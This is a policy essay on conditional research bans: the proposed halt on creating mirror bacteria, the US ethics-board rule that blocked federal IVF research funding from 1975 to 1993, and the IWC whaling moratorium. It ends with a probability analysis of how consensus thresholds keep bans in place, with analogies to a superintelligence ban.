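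Under this condition, the ban continues until somebody shows that mirror bacteria would not be deadly, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to make them. The condition is stricter than the one in the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, which allowed work to resume once there was adequate containment. Adamala and colleagues would forbid even mirror organisms with built-in safeguards. They argued that evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards, that accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories, and that somebody could fairly easily remove the safeguards from a mirror bacterium once it existed.

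They invited scientists, governments, funders, companies and the public to discuss the subject, and wanted regular reviews of any restrictions. But they did not say who would decide when the evidence had become compelling, or how many experts it would have to convince.

Retellings of the call have already changed its condition for lifting the halt. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the signatories asked for evidence that mirror bacteria "do not pose unacceptable risks", which is partly a question of values because people differ on which risks they will accept. Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* (2024) summarised the call as a halt "until more is known". New findings could meet that condition even if they confirmed the danger.

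Compelling evidence also seems hard to obtain. Adamala and colleagues suggested studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, provided that nobody made a mirror bacterium or its key precursors. Such studies might show that the body recognises more mirror molecules than the signatories feared, but not how a living, evolving organism would behave in soil or in the sea. The only direct test of that would be to make one and release it. The condition could therefore remain unresolved, with reassuring but indirect evidence accumulating and nobody entitled to decide that it is sufficient.

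### Statements, funders and the first binding rule

Ninety-six biotechnology experts signed a statement backing the warning in connection with a 2025 summit that marked fifty years since the Asilomar conference. The first international conference on mirror life met in Paris the same year, and most attendees agreed that nobody should create it. The Russian-language news site KZ24 (2026) reports that another conference took place at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026.

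Official advisers took similar positions. In Britain, an expert roundtable held by the Government Office for Science recommended preventing the development of mirror organisms that can replicate. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety warned of serious risks and called for broad scientific and public debate. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, asked governments to define "red lines", perhaps through a dedicated global forum, well before anyone could make a mirror organism.

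Without waiting for governments, two American science funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms. As of January 2026, no scientist was publicly known to be trying to create one.

In September 2026 the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life. The United States has come closest to a binding ban. A footnote in the U.S. Government policy treats creating mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, the first of the policy's seven prohibited outcomes. Wain-Hobson called the footnote "excellent" and in line with what many of the *Science* signatories wanted. The policy applies only to federally funded work, and according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), it is due to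 take effect in mid-November 2026.

The American ban does not include the condition about compelling evidence, and no finding would automatically end it. Other recent statements are equally absolute. In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, jointly affirmed that mirror organisms "should never be created". In July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the United States pursue laws, treaties and international engagement at the same time. RAND, which published the report, says it aims to prevent the creation of mirror life "by anyone, anywhere".

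The proposed ban on mirror life is becoming more permanent, and the condition that evidence of safety could lift it is disappearing. Expert groups on heritable genome editing also dropped a condition, that of consensus, but they did so as they moved towards permission. If scientists one day have good evidence that mirror life is safe, few institutions might still regard it as a reason to lift the restrictions.

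### Where to draw the line in earlier research

There is broad agreement that chemists should keep making mirror molecules. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) likewise reported that the original call was to halt work on mirror organisms but not research on useful molecules. It is harder to decide what to do about research that falls between mirror molecules and mirror organisms.

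Adamala and colleagues proposed stopping production of a complete mirror genome, or of a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They also suggested monitoring purchases of certain mirror building blocks. They wanted no new limits on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for other purposes, and thought much research on synthetic cells should continue.

A ban on research that aims to create mirror life would miss work that brings it closer unintentionally. Sebastian Oehm, one of the signatories, told Roberts, in *Mirror Microbes*, that much of the enabling technology "is not developed to make mirror life, it's developed for other reasons". Limits that applied early enough to cover such work would also obstruct research on medicines, while limits on only the last few steps would leave little to stop a determined group.

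The American policy leaves much of this unresolved. Its footnote mentions only organisms, so a project on precursors would go to the new independent review body only if someone judged that it might lead to a prohibited outcome. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern.

Others have proposed controls on supplies and tools. In October 2026, The Straits Times published a call to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. According to KZ24, *The Economist* also wants limits on AI systems that could help with mirror life research. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that studies emerging technologies, prefers a few clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks. He argued this at a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week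 2026 Day 1* (2026), and thinks the case is timely because public accounts of mirror life have gone beyond the science.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, an international group with four co-chairs, is working on where the limits should go and plans to publish recommendations. One co-chair is Margaret Hamburg, who in 2019 did not want "a vague moratorium" on heritable editing. Two others, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the *Science* article. Their expertise is useful for drafting rules, but a body that later judged whether the evidence of safety was compelling would need more members who had not already taken a side.

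### The dissent

Some scientists regard the danger as theoretical and think bans on research or funding are premature. Adamala and colleagues themselves described their analysis as "necessarily uncertain". Asimov Press found the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times in the technical report, but still concluded that it would be best not to find out what a mirror organism would do.

A mirror bacterium might also be weak, since it could use fewer of the nutrients in nature. The signatories replied that many common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that the environment and the insides of animals contain enough of these. They added that freedom from predators might make up for the disadvantage.

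According to KZ24, British government advisers raised a different doubt, noting that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues had argued that mirror bacteria might not need special means of attack, because bacteria can do harm simply by multiplying if nothing clears them from the body. Other scientists think the immune system might recognise some mirror molecules. If so, the danger to people would be smaller, but the bacteria could still spread in the environment.

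Both sides have to reason from mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria, so their disagreement is partly about which mistake would be worse. A mistaken ban would give up one way of making molecules that chemists can make by other means, whereas the damage could be global and irreversible if the critics are wrong. That difference justifies a ban on the organisms themselves, even if the worst outcome is unlikely.

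Kalra and her co-authors also reject waiting and adjusting the rules as evidence comes in. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of their report, their reasons are that there would be few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

The objection that restrictions might go too far is stronger, because limits on precursors would hinder useful research long before anyone could make a mirror organism. Some scientists have proposed guidelines for all synthetic organisms, whatever their handedness. That would avoid singling out mirror biology, but it would set aside the signatories' main claim, that reversing a cell's molecules removes many of the natural checks on it. Some signatories, writing in The Scientist, called themselves "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom and described the ban as a rare exception.

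### Why the timing resembles a ban on superintelligence

The earlier warnings in biology concerned techniques that researchers already had. Boyer and Cohen had joined plasmids before the 1974 letter, and two laboratories had made transmissible bird flu before the pause of 2012. Mirror organisms and superintelligence do not yet exist. People in both fields have warned against a goal that some of them helped bring closer, and critics call the danger speculative. Supporters of the warnings cannot prove the critics wrong by building either one, because if the warnings are right, building it would cause the disaster.

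Mirror life and superintelligence differ most in what people would give up under a ban. Few people stand to make money from mirror bacteria, and useful mirror molecules are available without them. AI companies are competing to build more capable systems and expect large profits from them. A few public agencies and foundations can cut off much of the likely funding for mirror life, but not for superintelligence. A mirror organism is also easier to define than superintelligence, since chemists can test the handedness of a molecule.

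The restraint on mirror life is also untested, because nobody has yet had to refrain from making a mirror organism that was within reach, or to refrain while a rival country seemed about to make one. Homeland Security Newswire lists people who might still try, including those who reject the warning, those who believe they can control the risk, and those who imagine a weapon they could control.

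## The US ethics board rule on IVF research, 1975 to 1993

In August 1975, the US government restricted federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by requiring an Ethics Advisory Board to review each project first. The scientists who warned against mirror life did not say who should judge whether the evidence of its safety was good enough. The board reported in 1979 that IVF research could be ethically acceptable, and officials disbanded it in 1980. The review requirement stayed in force, so for thirteen years no project could get the review it needed.

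### The rule and its drafts

*Protection of Human Subjects* (1975), a regulation of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, barred the department from funding any proposal involving human IVF until the ethics board had reviewed it and had "rendered advice as to its acceptability from an ethical standpoint". The department became HHS in 1980.

The rule required only that the board give advice, so the department's secretary could in principle fund a project the board disliked. Neither scientists nor the public had to agree. In its published reasons, however, the department described the review as "for approval", and a secretary would have found it awkward to overrule a negative opinion.

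In an earlier draft, from November 1973, officials proposed that the department should not pay for placing embryos in women until scientific reviewers were satisfied that animal studies, including work on primates, had shown the technique to be safe. By 1975 they had dropped the safety test and kept the ethical review. They thought detailed rules were premature because scientists could not yet keep embryos alive for long outside the body. Most people who commented supported requiring only a review.

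The department used the same document to end a different moratorium. In 1974 Congress had stopped most federally funded research on living fetuses before or after an abortion until a new national commission made recommendations, which were due within four months of the commission taking office. The commission reported in May 1975, and in August the department lifted its own parallel moratorium. One report was enough to end that ban, whereas the IVF rule required a separate review for every project indefinitely and set no deadline for the secretary to appoint the reviewers.

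The regulation also let the secretary waive specific requirements, but only with the board's approval, so no waiver was possible without a board. To fund IVF research, a secretary would have had to appoint a board or amend the regulation.

### The board's one application

Joseph Califano, President Carter's secretary of health, education, and welfare (HEW), appointed the Ethics Advisory Board in September 1977, two years after the rule took effect. The board's 1979 report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, called the result of this delay a "de facto moratorium" on federally supported work.

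Vanderbilt University applied for a grant in 1977. Scientific reviewers approved the proposal, and in May 1978 the board agreed to consider it. That July Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England. In September Califano asked the board to look at IVF in general as well as the Vanderbilt project. The board's thirteen members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and a department-store executive. They held eleven public hearings around the country and received more than 2,000 letters, postcards and statements.

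Some witnesses wanted a permanent ban. According to *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) by Americans United for Life, a group that opposes abortion, the theologian Paul Ramsey testified that public policy should never allow IVF, partly because the country was already deeply divided over abortion. But many women told the board that they would accept whatever risks were involved to have a child of their own.

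The board reported on 4 May 1979. Its members agreed that a human embryo deserved "profound respect", though not necessarily all the rights of a person. They found research on human IVF acceptable under these conditions:

1. It follows the existing rules on research with human subjects.
2. Its main purpose is to establish whether IVF is safe and effective, and it seeks important information that researchers cannot reasonably get in another way.
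3. The donors of eggs and sperm have consented to that specific use.
4. Researchers keep no embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.
5. The public hears about it if evidence begins to show a higher risk of abnormal children than in natural reproduction.
6. If researchers place an embryo in a woman, the egg and sperm come from a lawfully married couple.

The board also had to decide what "acceptable from an ethical standpoint" meant. It considered two readings, "clearly ethically right" and "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted", and chose the second. This let it approve the research while admitting that many people had serious objections. If the rule had required society's agreement, the board could hardly have reached the same conclusion after those hearings.

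The board declined to say whether the government should fund IVF research or how much it should spend. It sent the Vanderbilt application back to the NIH, which was to check it against the new criteria. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that the situation was about to change. The article was already calling the review requirement a ban, and claimed that Louise Brown could not have been born in the United States. That was an exaggeration, since the rule applied only to federal money. But the change did not come, and the department never funded the Vanderbilt project.

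### How the board disappeared

In 1978 Congress created another ethics body, a President's Commission on ethical problems in medicine and research. According to *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, policymakers failed to see that the two bodies had different jobs. The commission was a forum for national debate on broad questions, whereas the board could examine individual research projects. Congress persuaded the department to divert the board's money to the commission. In 1980, at the direction of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the department disbanded the board, violating its own regulations, which still required one.

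Closing the board in 1980 turned a requirement for case-by-case review into a ban on funding, although the wording of the rule had not changed. The department could not lawfully fund a project without the board's opinion, and after the closure nobody could give one. The board had answered the main ethical question in its general findings of 1979, but those findings did not satisfy the rule, which required a review of each application.

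No legislator had voted to ban IVF research, and no official had to defend a ban. A law that prohibited superintelligence until a named panel approved it could become permanent in the same way if a later government cut the panel's budget or left its seats empty.

### Why nobody replaced it

The halt may have begun through confusion, but it seems less accidental after 1988. That year the Office of Technology Assessment drew attention to the missing board in a report on infertility. The department promised to restore the board and published a charter for one with 21 members. Nearly 200 people signed comments on the proposal, and a clear majority were in favour. Officials drafted a revised charter, but nobody signed it before President Reagan left office, and the Bush administration did not appoint a board either.

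Abortion politics were the most likely reason the board was left unappointed. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Lack of Infertility Study Funds Hit" (1989) describes a congressional report that blamed pressure from the anti-abortion movement for the lack of funding. Ted Weiss, the New York Democrat who chaired the subcommittee behind the report, said the department was using a "Catch-22" as an excuse. Five of the 39 members of the full committee dissented. They argued that people had scientific and philosophical grounds, as well as religious ones, for believing that life begins at conception, and they questioned spending money on infertility while AIDS research needed it. These were serious arguments for refusing funds, but opponents of the research never had to win a vote on them, because leaving the board unappointed also blocked the funding.

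Restoring the board might not have released any money under Reagan or Bush. In March 1988 HHS stopped funding the transplantation of fetal tissue from induced abortions while a 21-member panel considered the ethics. The NIH had to assemble the panel because there was no standing board to ask. The panel voted 17 to 4 that funding was acceptable with safeguards, and the NIH director agreed. The secretary nevertheless extended the moratorium indefinitely in November 1989, and it lasted until President Clinton lifted it in January 1993. An administration opposed to IVF research could have ignored a board's advice in the same way, but it would have had to openly reject particular projects.

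Congress also failed to set up a working ethics body of its own. It created a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in 1985, which did not meet until September 1988. The committee answered to a board of twelve members of Congress, and the senators on that board then split over abortion rights and could not agree on who should chair it. The committee expired a year after its first meeting without issuing a report.

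Opponents of embryo research had reason to expect little from another board. In an essay for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, a writer who testified for the US Catholic bishops calls at least five of seven federal panels on embryo or fetal research "overwhelmingly biased". The panels' support for research does not prove bias, but a side that expects to lose before any likely panel has a strong incentive to prevent one from being formed.

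### The clinics and the missing research

Private clinics did not need the board's opinion. The first American IVF baby, Elizabeth Carr, was born in Norfolk, Virginia, in December 1981, more than three years after Louise Brown's birth and over a year after the board closed. By 1989 the House subcommittee was calling IVF an established medical procedure, although only 6% of initial attempts led to a birth.

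Nobody knows how much research the rule prevented. The Office of Technology Assessment reported an NIH estimate that scientists had held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because they knew nobody could review them. Florence Haseltine, who directed the NIH's Center for Population Research, thought about 100 proposals a year would arrive if such work became eligible, which is several times the NIH estimate on an annual basis. Both figures concern applications that scientists never submitted, many of which might have failed scientific review.

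The effect on knowledge is better documented. A National Academies report attributed the limits of IVF treatment at the time to gaps in basic reproductive biology, which existed partly because ethical disputes had kept federal money from the research. In The Scientist's *Research on the Unborn*, the embryologist Clifford Grobstein complained that confused public policy was hampering the science. He did not object to strict rules in themselves, and accepted that research on human subjects should never be easy.

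The public also lost a means of supervising the clinics. Another book from the National Academies observed that IVF had gone from experiment to treatment without federal oversight, and that clinics were free to ignore the minimum standards of their professional societies. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board had expected clinics to open whatever the government did, some of them without proper research controls, and thought that federal support might encourage better studies and help to prevent abuse. The halt therefore mostly affected researchers who would have had to accept the board's conditions, and did not restrict people working without federal funds.

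The gap persisted long after Congress repealed the rule. In 2004 another advisory body, the President's Council on Bioethics, said that weak oversight of assisted reproduction was putting the future of the resulting children at risk. The council urged the government to fund more studies of these children and their families, according to Relias Media's *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*.

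IVF spread and improved in the United States, and not everyone thinks the rule harmed it. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments* states that IVF "successfully evolved without government contributions" there. But its growth does not show how many failed attempts earlier research might have spared patients, or whether better studies would have found risks sooner.

People who object to embryo research on moral grounds could count the halt as a gain, since their taxes did not pay for such work. But it did little to protect embryos. Representative Christopher Smith, a New Jersey Republican who opposed IVF, told a House hearing that clinics were pouring tens of thousands of embryos "down the drain".

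### The repeal and the Dickey-Wicker amendment

Critics of the halt disagreed about the remedy. The House subcommittee wanted to exempt IVF research from the board's review and put the NIH director in charge. Hanna, Cook-Deegan and Nishimi, who studied the record of national bioethics bodies, recommended reviving the board and creating a new presidential commission.

Congress removed the requirement in the NIH Revitalization Act of 10 June 1993, before any board had cleared a project for funding. The act, available on GovInfo, provides that the paragraph on IVF "shall not have any legal effect". The rule had been in force for almost 18 years, and the board had existed for about three of them.

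The NIH then convened a Human Embryo Research Panel to advise on what it should fund. In September 1994 the panel recommended funding some embryo research, including, in limited circumstances, research on embryos created for the purpose. Clinton ruled out paying for the creation of research embryos but let the NIH fund work on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The agency was still preparing its guidelines when Congress intervened in January 1996.

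The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars HHS from funding the creation of human embryos for research. It also bars funding for research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more risk than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb. *Revisiting selected ethical aspects of current clinical in vitro fertilization (IVF) practice* criticizes the continued exclusion of IVF from federal research funding. This overstates the restriction, because the amendment does not cover studies that leave embryos unharmed, such as research on the health of children born through IVF.

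Unlike the 1975 rule, the amendment is a deliberate ban. It doesn't require a review or name anyone to decide whether research may proceed. The 1975 rule stayed in force until someone acted to end it, but Congress must renew the amendment with each budget, as it must the rider on heritable editing, and has kept doing so.

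## The 1982 whaling moratorium and its three-quarters rule

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body of governments that regulates whaling, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Whaling has little in common with laboratory research, but the moratorium is a long-running test of a ban that depends on scientific assessment and that only a three-quarters majority can reverse. The US halt on IVF research lasted because officials had disbanded the board that was supposed to review that research. The IWC, by contrast, never stopped meeting, and its scientists produced a method for setting safe catches, yet the moratorium is still in force forty years after it took effect.

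### What the commission decided in 1982

Governments set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. It failed to conserve them, and by the 1960s whalers were killing more than 70,000 whales a year. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* cites an IWC estimate that 2.9 million were killed in the twentieth century.

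In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) added paragraph 10(e) to the Schedule, the list of binding rules attached to the whaling treaty. The paragraph, quoted in California Coastal Commission (2010), set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season. It said that the provision "will be kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice", and that by 1990 at the latest the IWC would assess comprehensively how the decision had affected whale stocks, and would consider changing the provision and setting "other catch limits".

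These words commit governments to a review, an assessment and a discussion, but do not guarantee that any finding would reopen the hunt. In its *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002), the commission said the wording implied that better knowledge might one day allow catches from some stocks. It also gave two reasons for the 1982 decision. Scientists had lacked the information to apply the existing method of setting catch limits, which research could supply. Governments had also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, a dispute that research could not resolve.

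The 1990 deadline applied to the assessment, not the ban. When a British member of parliament later asked about extending the zero limits from 1990 to 1999, the minister replied that they were already "of indefinite duration", according to Hansard's *International whaling conference*.

### Three-quarters to start and three-quarters to stop

Any change to the Schedule, including a new catch limit, needs three-quarters of the votes cast. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the change takes effect after 90 days, but it does not bind a member that has lodged an objection by then.

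The three-quarters rule favours whatever is already in the Schedule, as supermajority rules generally do. Before the moratorium passed in 1982, just over a quarter of the voting members could have blocked it. Since then, the same share has been able to keep it in place. If all 89 current members voted, 67 would have to agree to allow commercial whaling again, so 23 could prevent it.

In June 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution declaring the moratorium no longer necessary. A simple majority could pass a resolution, but changing the Schedule would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

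The rule can also block proposals that the science supports and most governments favour. In 2002, members voted on renewing the quota of bowhead whales for indigenous hunters in Alaska and the Russian Far East. The commission's scientists agreed that the stock could sustain the hunt. The commission's report on the *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) records 32 votes in favour, 11 against and 2 abstentions. The proposal received 74.4% of the votes cast, and one more vote in favour would have been enough. Some of the eleven opponents said they voted no because of how the commission had treated Japan, not because of the condition of the bowheads.

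### The scientists' method and its reception

After 1982 the commission's Scientific Committee began a review of whale stocks. It spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure (RMP), a method for calculating catch limits that allows for poor data, which was part of the reason the earlier method had failed. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reports that the RMP would ban hunting of any population that had fallen below 54% of its size before hunting began, and would keep quotas low enough for populations to grow beyond 70% of that size.

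The first vote, at Glasgow in 1992, went fairly well for the scientists. Sixteen of the 28 members present supported a resolution to set up the framework for future quotas, and 11 abstained (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Only Norway voted against, because it wanted the moratorium to end at once.

But at Kyoto in 1993, the commission declined to adopt the finished RMP. Philip Hammond, a British scientist, resigned as chair of the Scientific Committee. He told The Independent that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". In his resignation letter he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous recommendations on a matter of primary importance "with contempt". Hammond expected difficult debates on humane killing and international observers to follow adoption of the RMP, and he did not claim that adopting it would have ended the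 moratorium.

*Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reply in the same newspaper, asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the commission instead. It also objected that nobody outside the committee had yet verified its computer simulations.

The second objection was weaker a year later. By then the Scientific Committee had answered the concerns raised in a review by the US National Marine Fisheries Service. In May 1994 the commission accepted the RMP, agreeing in its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) that the procedure completed "the main scientific component" of a system for managing commercial whaling. But the resolution barred anyone from using the RMP until the commission had agreed on all the other components and written them into the Schedule.

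At that meeting Japan also asked for an interim quota of 50 minke whales, a small and relatively numerous species, for four coastal communities. The commission's *Final Press Release* (1994) gives the result as 9 votes for, 14 against and 7 abstentions. The request did not win even a simple majority, so the three-quarters rule did not affect the result. Japan repeated the request in later years, and the commission kept refusing.

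### Sixteen years of talks about inspection

The main component still missing in 1994 was a system of inspection and observation to catch whalers who under-reported their kills. The commission also wanted more international cooperation in counting whales and a way to keep total catches within the limits. It set up a working group that year.

Progress was slow, and in 2000 Masayuki Komatsu, a Japanese delegate, accused the United States, Britain and New Zealand of deliberately delaying the discussions (The Japan Times, *IWC stands by whaling ban*, 2000). Members resolved the same year that the work should proceed quickly. But after a meeting in Monaco in February 2001 they still had to agree on how many international observers to have, how to track ships, how often whalers should report, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, how to check the origin of meat on sale, and who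 would pay. In response, they created three more working groups at a special meeting in October 2002.

By 2007 members of the International Whaling Commission were calling the situation an impasse. The commission then brought in a Harvard professor and two experienced diplomats to advise it on negotiation. In 2008 members agreed to seek consensus wherever possible and to vote only as a last resort. They also listed 33 issues that mattered to at least one government, including ethics, trade sanctions and climate change as well as the inspection scheme.

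Under the chair's 2010 compromise, the commission would have suspended the moratorium for ten years if Japan, Norway and Iceland cut their combined catch of about 1,500 whales a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *International Whaling Commission puts decision on whaling moratorium on hold* (2010). In the text of the proposal, the International Whaling Commission (2010) identified catch limits and international trade as the hardest points. The deal failed at Agadir, Morocco, in June, when key countries insisted that it lead to a gradual end to all whaling. Norway's commissioner, Karsten Klepsvik, called that "an impossible situation". According to IISD's *62nd IWC meeting postpones decision on lifting moratorium* (2010), members said they were close to agreement on several matters, but the moratorium was among those still unresolved.

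Fewer whales might have died under the proposal than under the moratorium, which the whaling countries were able to avoid. Many opponents still would not accept legal commercial whaling in return, because they had come to see the moratorium as worth defending for its own sake.

### Whether the commission ignored its own condition

The case against the commission is that it asked for a scientific solution, received one that its scientists unanimously supported, and then added requirements. Hammond's resignation is good evidence for this because he came from an anti-whaling country. The Independent reported at the time that the United States, Britain, Australia and their allies aimed to extend the moratorium indefinitely, however healthy the stocks became.

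The wording of paragraph 10(e) makes the charge harder to support, because governments had promised to consider new limits and they did. In its 2002 statement, the commission nevertheless admitted that the paragraph gave whaling countries reason to expect more than a discussion.

The demand for inspection was also well founded. The 1994 resolution records that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. A catch limit protects whales only if whalers report their kills accurately. False records could also distort the scientists' calculations, so the commission ordered an investigation of past catch data and asked the Scientific Committee to work out the consequences.

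But inspection cannot explain the whole delay. In the policy paper *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK government says that it opposes all whaling except limited aboriginal subsistence hunting, and that there is no humane way to kill whales at sea. A government with those views has no reason to finish an inspection scheme meant to let commercial whaling restart. Some negotiators plainly did not want the talks to succeed, though Komatsu did not prove that anyone had delayed them on purpose.

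Opponents of whaling were entitled to act on their values. The commission is a political body, and no treaty obliges a government to approve of killing whales once the population can bear it. But the members had made the condition for lifting the moratorium purely scientific, although they were already divided over the ethics in 1982. Whaling countries could then complain of bad faith whenever their opponents raised an ethical objection, which gave opponents a motive to present such objections as technical ones. The process stalled because the scientists had done their part and could not settle the remaining dispute.

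### Objections, reservations and research permits

Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982, so it has never been bound by it. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, Norwegians took about 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban. Norway stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season and resumed in 1993, a month after the International Whaling Commission's Kyoto meeting declined to adopt the Revised Management Procedure for setting catch limits.

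Iceland did not object to the moratorium in 1982. It left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium (WWF, 2007). Members disputed whether a country could leave and rejoin on better terms, and accepted Iceland by 19 votes to 18. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium under pressure from the United States and turned to research whaling instead. The treaty lets any government issue permits to kill whales for scientific purposes and sets no limit on the number. Japanese ships made their last commercial trip to the Antarctic in the 1986/87 season and returned under a research permit the next season, and the meat still went on sale.

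Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". Japan took no whales there in the 2014/15 season, but took 335 the following season under a new research programme. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in the North Pacific.

The table adds up figures from the commission's *Total catches*, which include whales that hunters killed but lost. Each year's total includes catches from the Antarctic season that began that year.

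| Year | Japan | Norway | Iceland | Grounds for the hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2,769 | 379 | 116 | Objection (Japan, Norway), research (Iceland) |
| 1988 | 241 | 29 | 78 | Research |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 639 | 39 | Research (Japan, Iceland), objection (Norway) |
| 2014 | 196 | 736 | 161 | Research (Japan), objection (Norway), reservation (Iceland) |
| 2018 | 640 | 454 | 152 | Research (Japan), objection (Norway), reservation (Iceland) |
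| 2022 | 270 | 581 | 148 | Outside the commission (Japan), objection (Norway), reservation (Iceland) |

The Soviet Union, which had also objected, killed another 3,028 whales in the Antarctic in 1986/87 and then stopped. The moratorium therefore cut catches sharply within two years, but the exits later reversed part of the gain. Japan, however, gave up the Antarctic hunt when it left, and in 2022 it killed fewer than half as many whales as in 2018.

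Statista counts 6,718 whales killed in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023 across all types of whaling, including aboriginal hunts, which the moratorium does not cover. The ban and a collapse in demand both contributed to this decline. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that people in Japan ate around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now eat roughly 5,000. Japan, Norway and Iceland have still killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024).

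These exits probably also made the deadlock easier to live with. Countries that wanted to hunt could do so lawfully, so they could tolerate a moratorium they had no chance of repealing, and its defenders did not have to offer them concessions. Each exit harmed only the whales that the country's own ships killed. A similar right to object in a treaty on superintelligence would be far more dangerous, since one country's system could affect everybody.

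### The position in 2026

The commission met at Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, with four co-sponsors, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Its supporters gave up on the last day without a vote, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026), published by Mongabay. At the same meeting, the three-quarters rule blocked a proposal favored by opponents of whaling. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, first proposed in the late 1990s, fell four votes short.

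Norway has a quota of 1,400 minke whales for 2026, which its whalers are unlikely to fill, and Japan has authorised a catch of up to 412 whales. Iceland's whalers stayed in port in 2024 and 2025, partly because demand was weak. They resumed hunting in June 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest*, 2026) and had killed 80 fin whales by the autumn. The Icelandic government plans to introduce a bill next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters. Unlike the commission, Iceland's parliament could do this without any other country's agreement.

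## Rules that require consensus to proceed: how they work as vetoes

Just over a quarter of the voting governments in the International Whaling Commission can keep its moratorium in force, without presenting evidence or agreeing on their reasons. The rule favours the status quo because only change requires agreement. This advantage is greatest under unanimity, where any single member can veto a change. If the threshold counts all members and not just those who vote, an undecided member who abstains has the same effect as one who votes against lifting the ban.

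A ban on superintelligence until there was consensus would also let objectors block development by withholding agreement. For now, legislators must agree before they can stop a company, and the company needs nobody's agreement to carry on. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* is the transcript of a podcast debate in which Ball defended that arrangement. He said America's founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and made it hard to pass new laws. Tegmark wanted companies to persuade others before they built anything so dangerous.

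### Twenty judges

Suppose twenty experts independently judge whether a technology is safe. Each calls a safe technology safe with probability 0.8, and mistakes an unsafe one for safe with probability 0.3. The chance that exactly k of them say yes is C(20, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(20 − k), where q is 0.8 for a safe technology and 0.3 for an unsafe one, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from twenty. Adding up these chances for every k from the required number of yes votes up to twenty gives the following chances of approval.

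| Yes votes needed | Chance that a safe technology passes | Chance that an unsafe technology passes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (majority) | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| 14 | 91% | 1 in 3,800 |
| 15 (three-quarters) | 80% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 18 | 21% | 1 in 27 million |
| 20 (unanimity) | 1.2% | 1 in 29 billion |

Under a majority rule, these experts rarely approve an unsafe technology or keep a safe one banned. Requiring 18 votes almost never lets an unsafe technology through, but it keeps a safe one banned about four times out of five. Under unanimity, a safe technology stays banned almost 99 times out of 100, even though each expert has an 80% chance of recognising that it is safe.

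Adding experts makes a majority vote more reliable but makes unanimity harder to reach. Five such experts would all approve a safe technology 33% of the time, and ten would do so 11% of the time. A government that consulted more experts to be thorough would therefore make the ban less likely to end under a no-objection rule.

Undecided judges have a similar effect. If five of the twenty say they don't know, the other fifteen cannot meet a threshold of 18. A safe technology can still win a majority of all twenty, but its chance of doing so falls from 99.7% to 84%.

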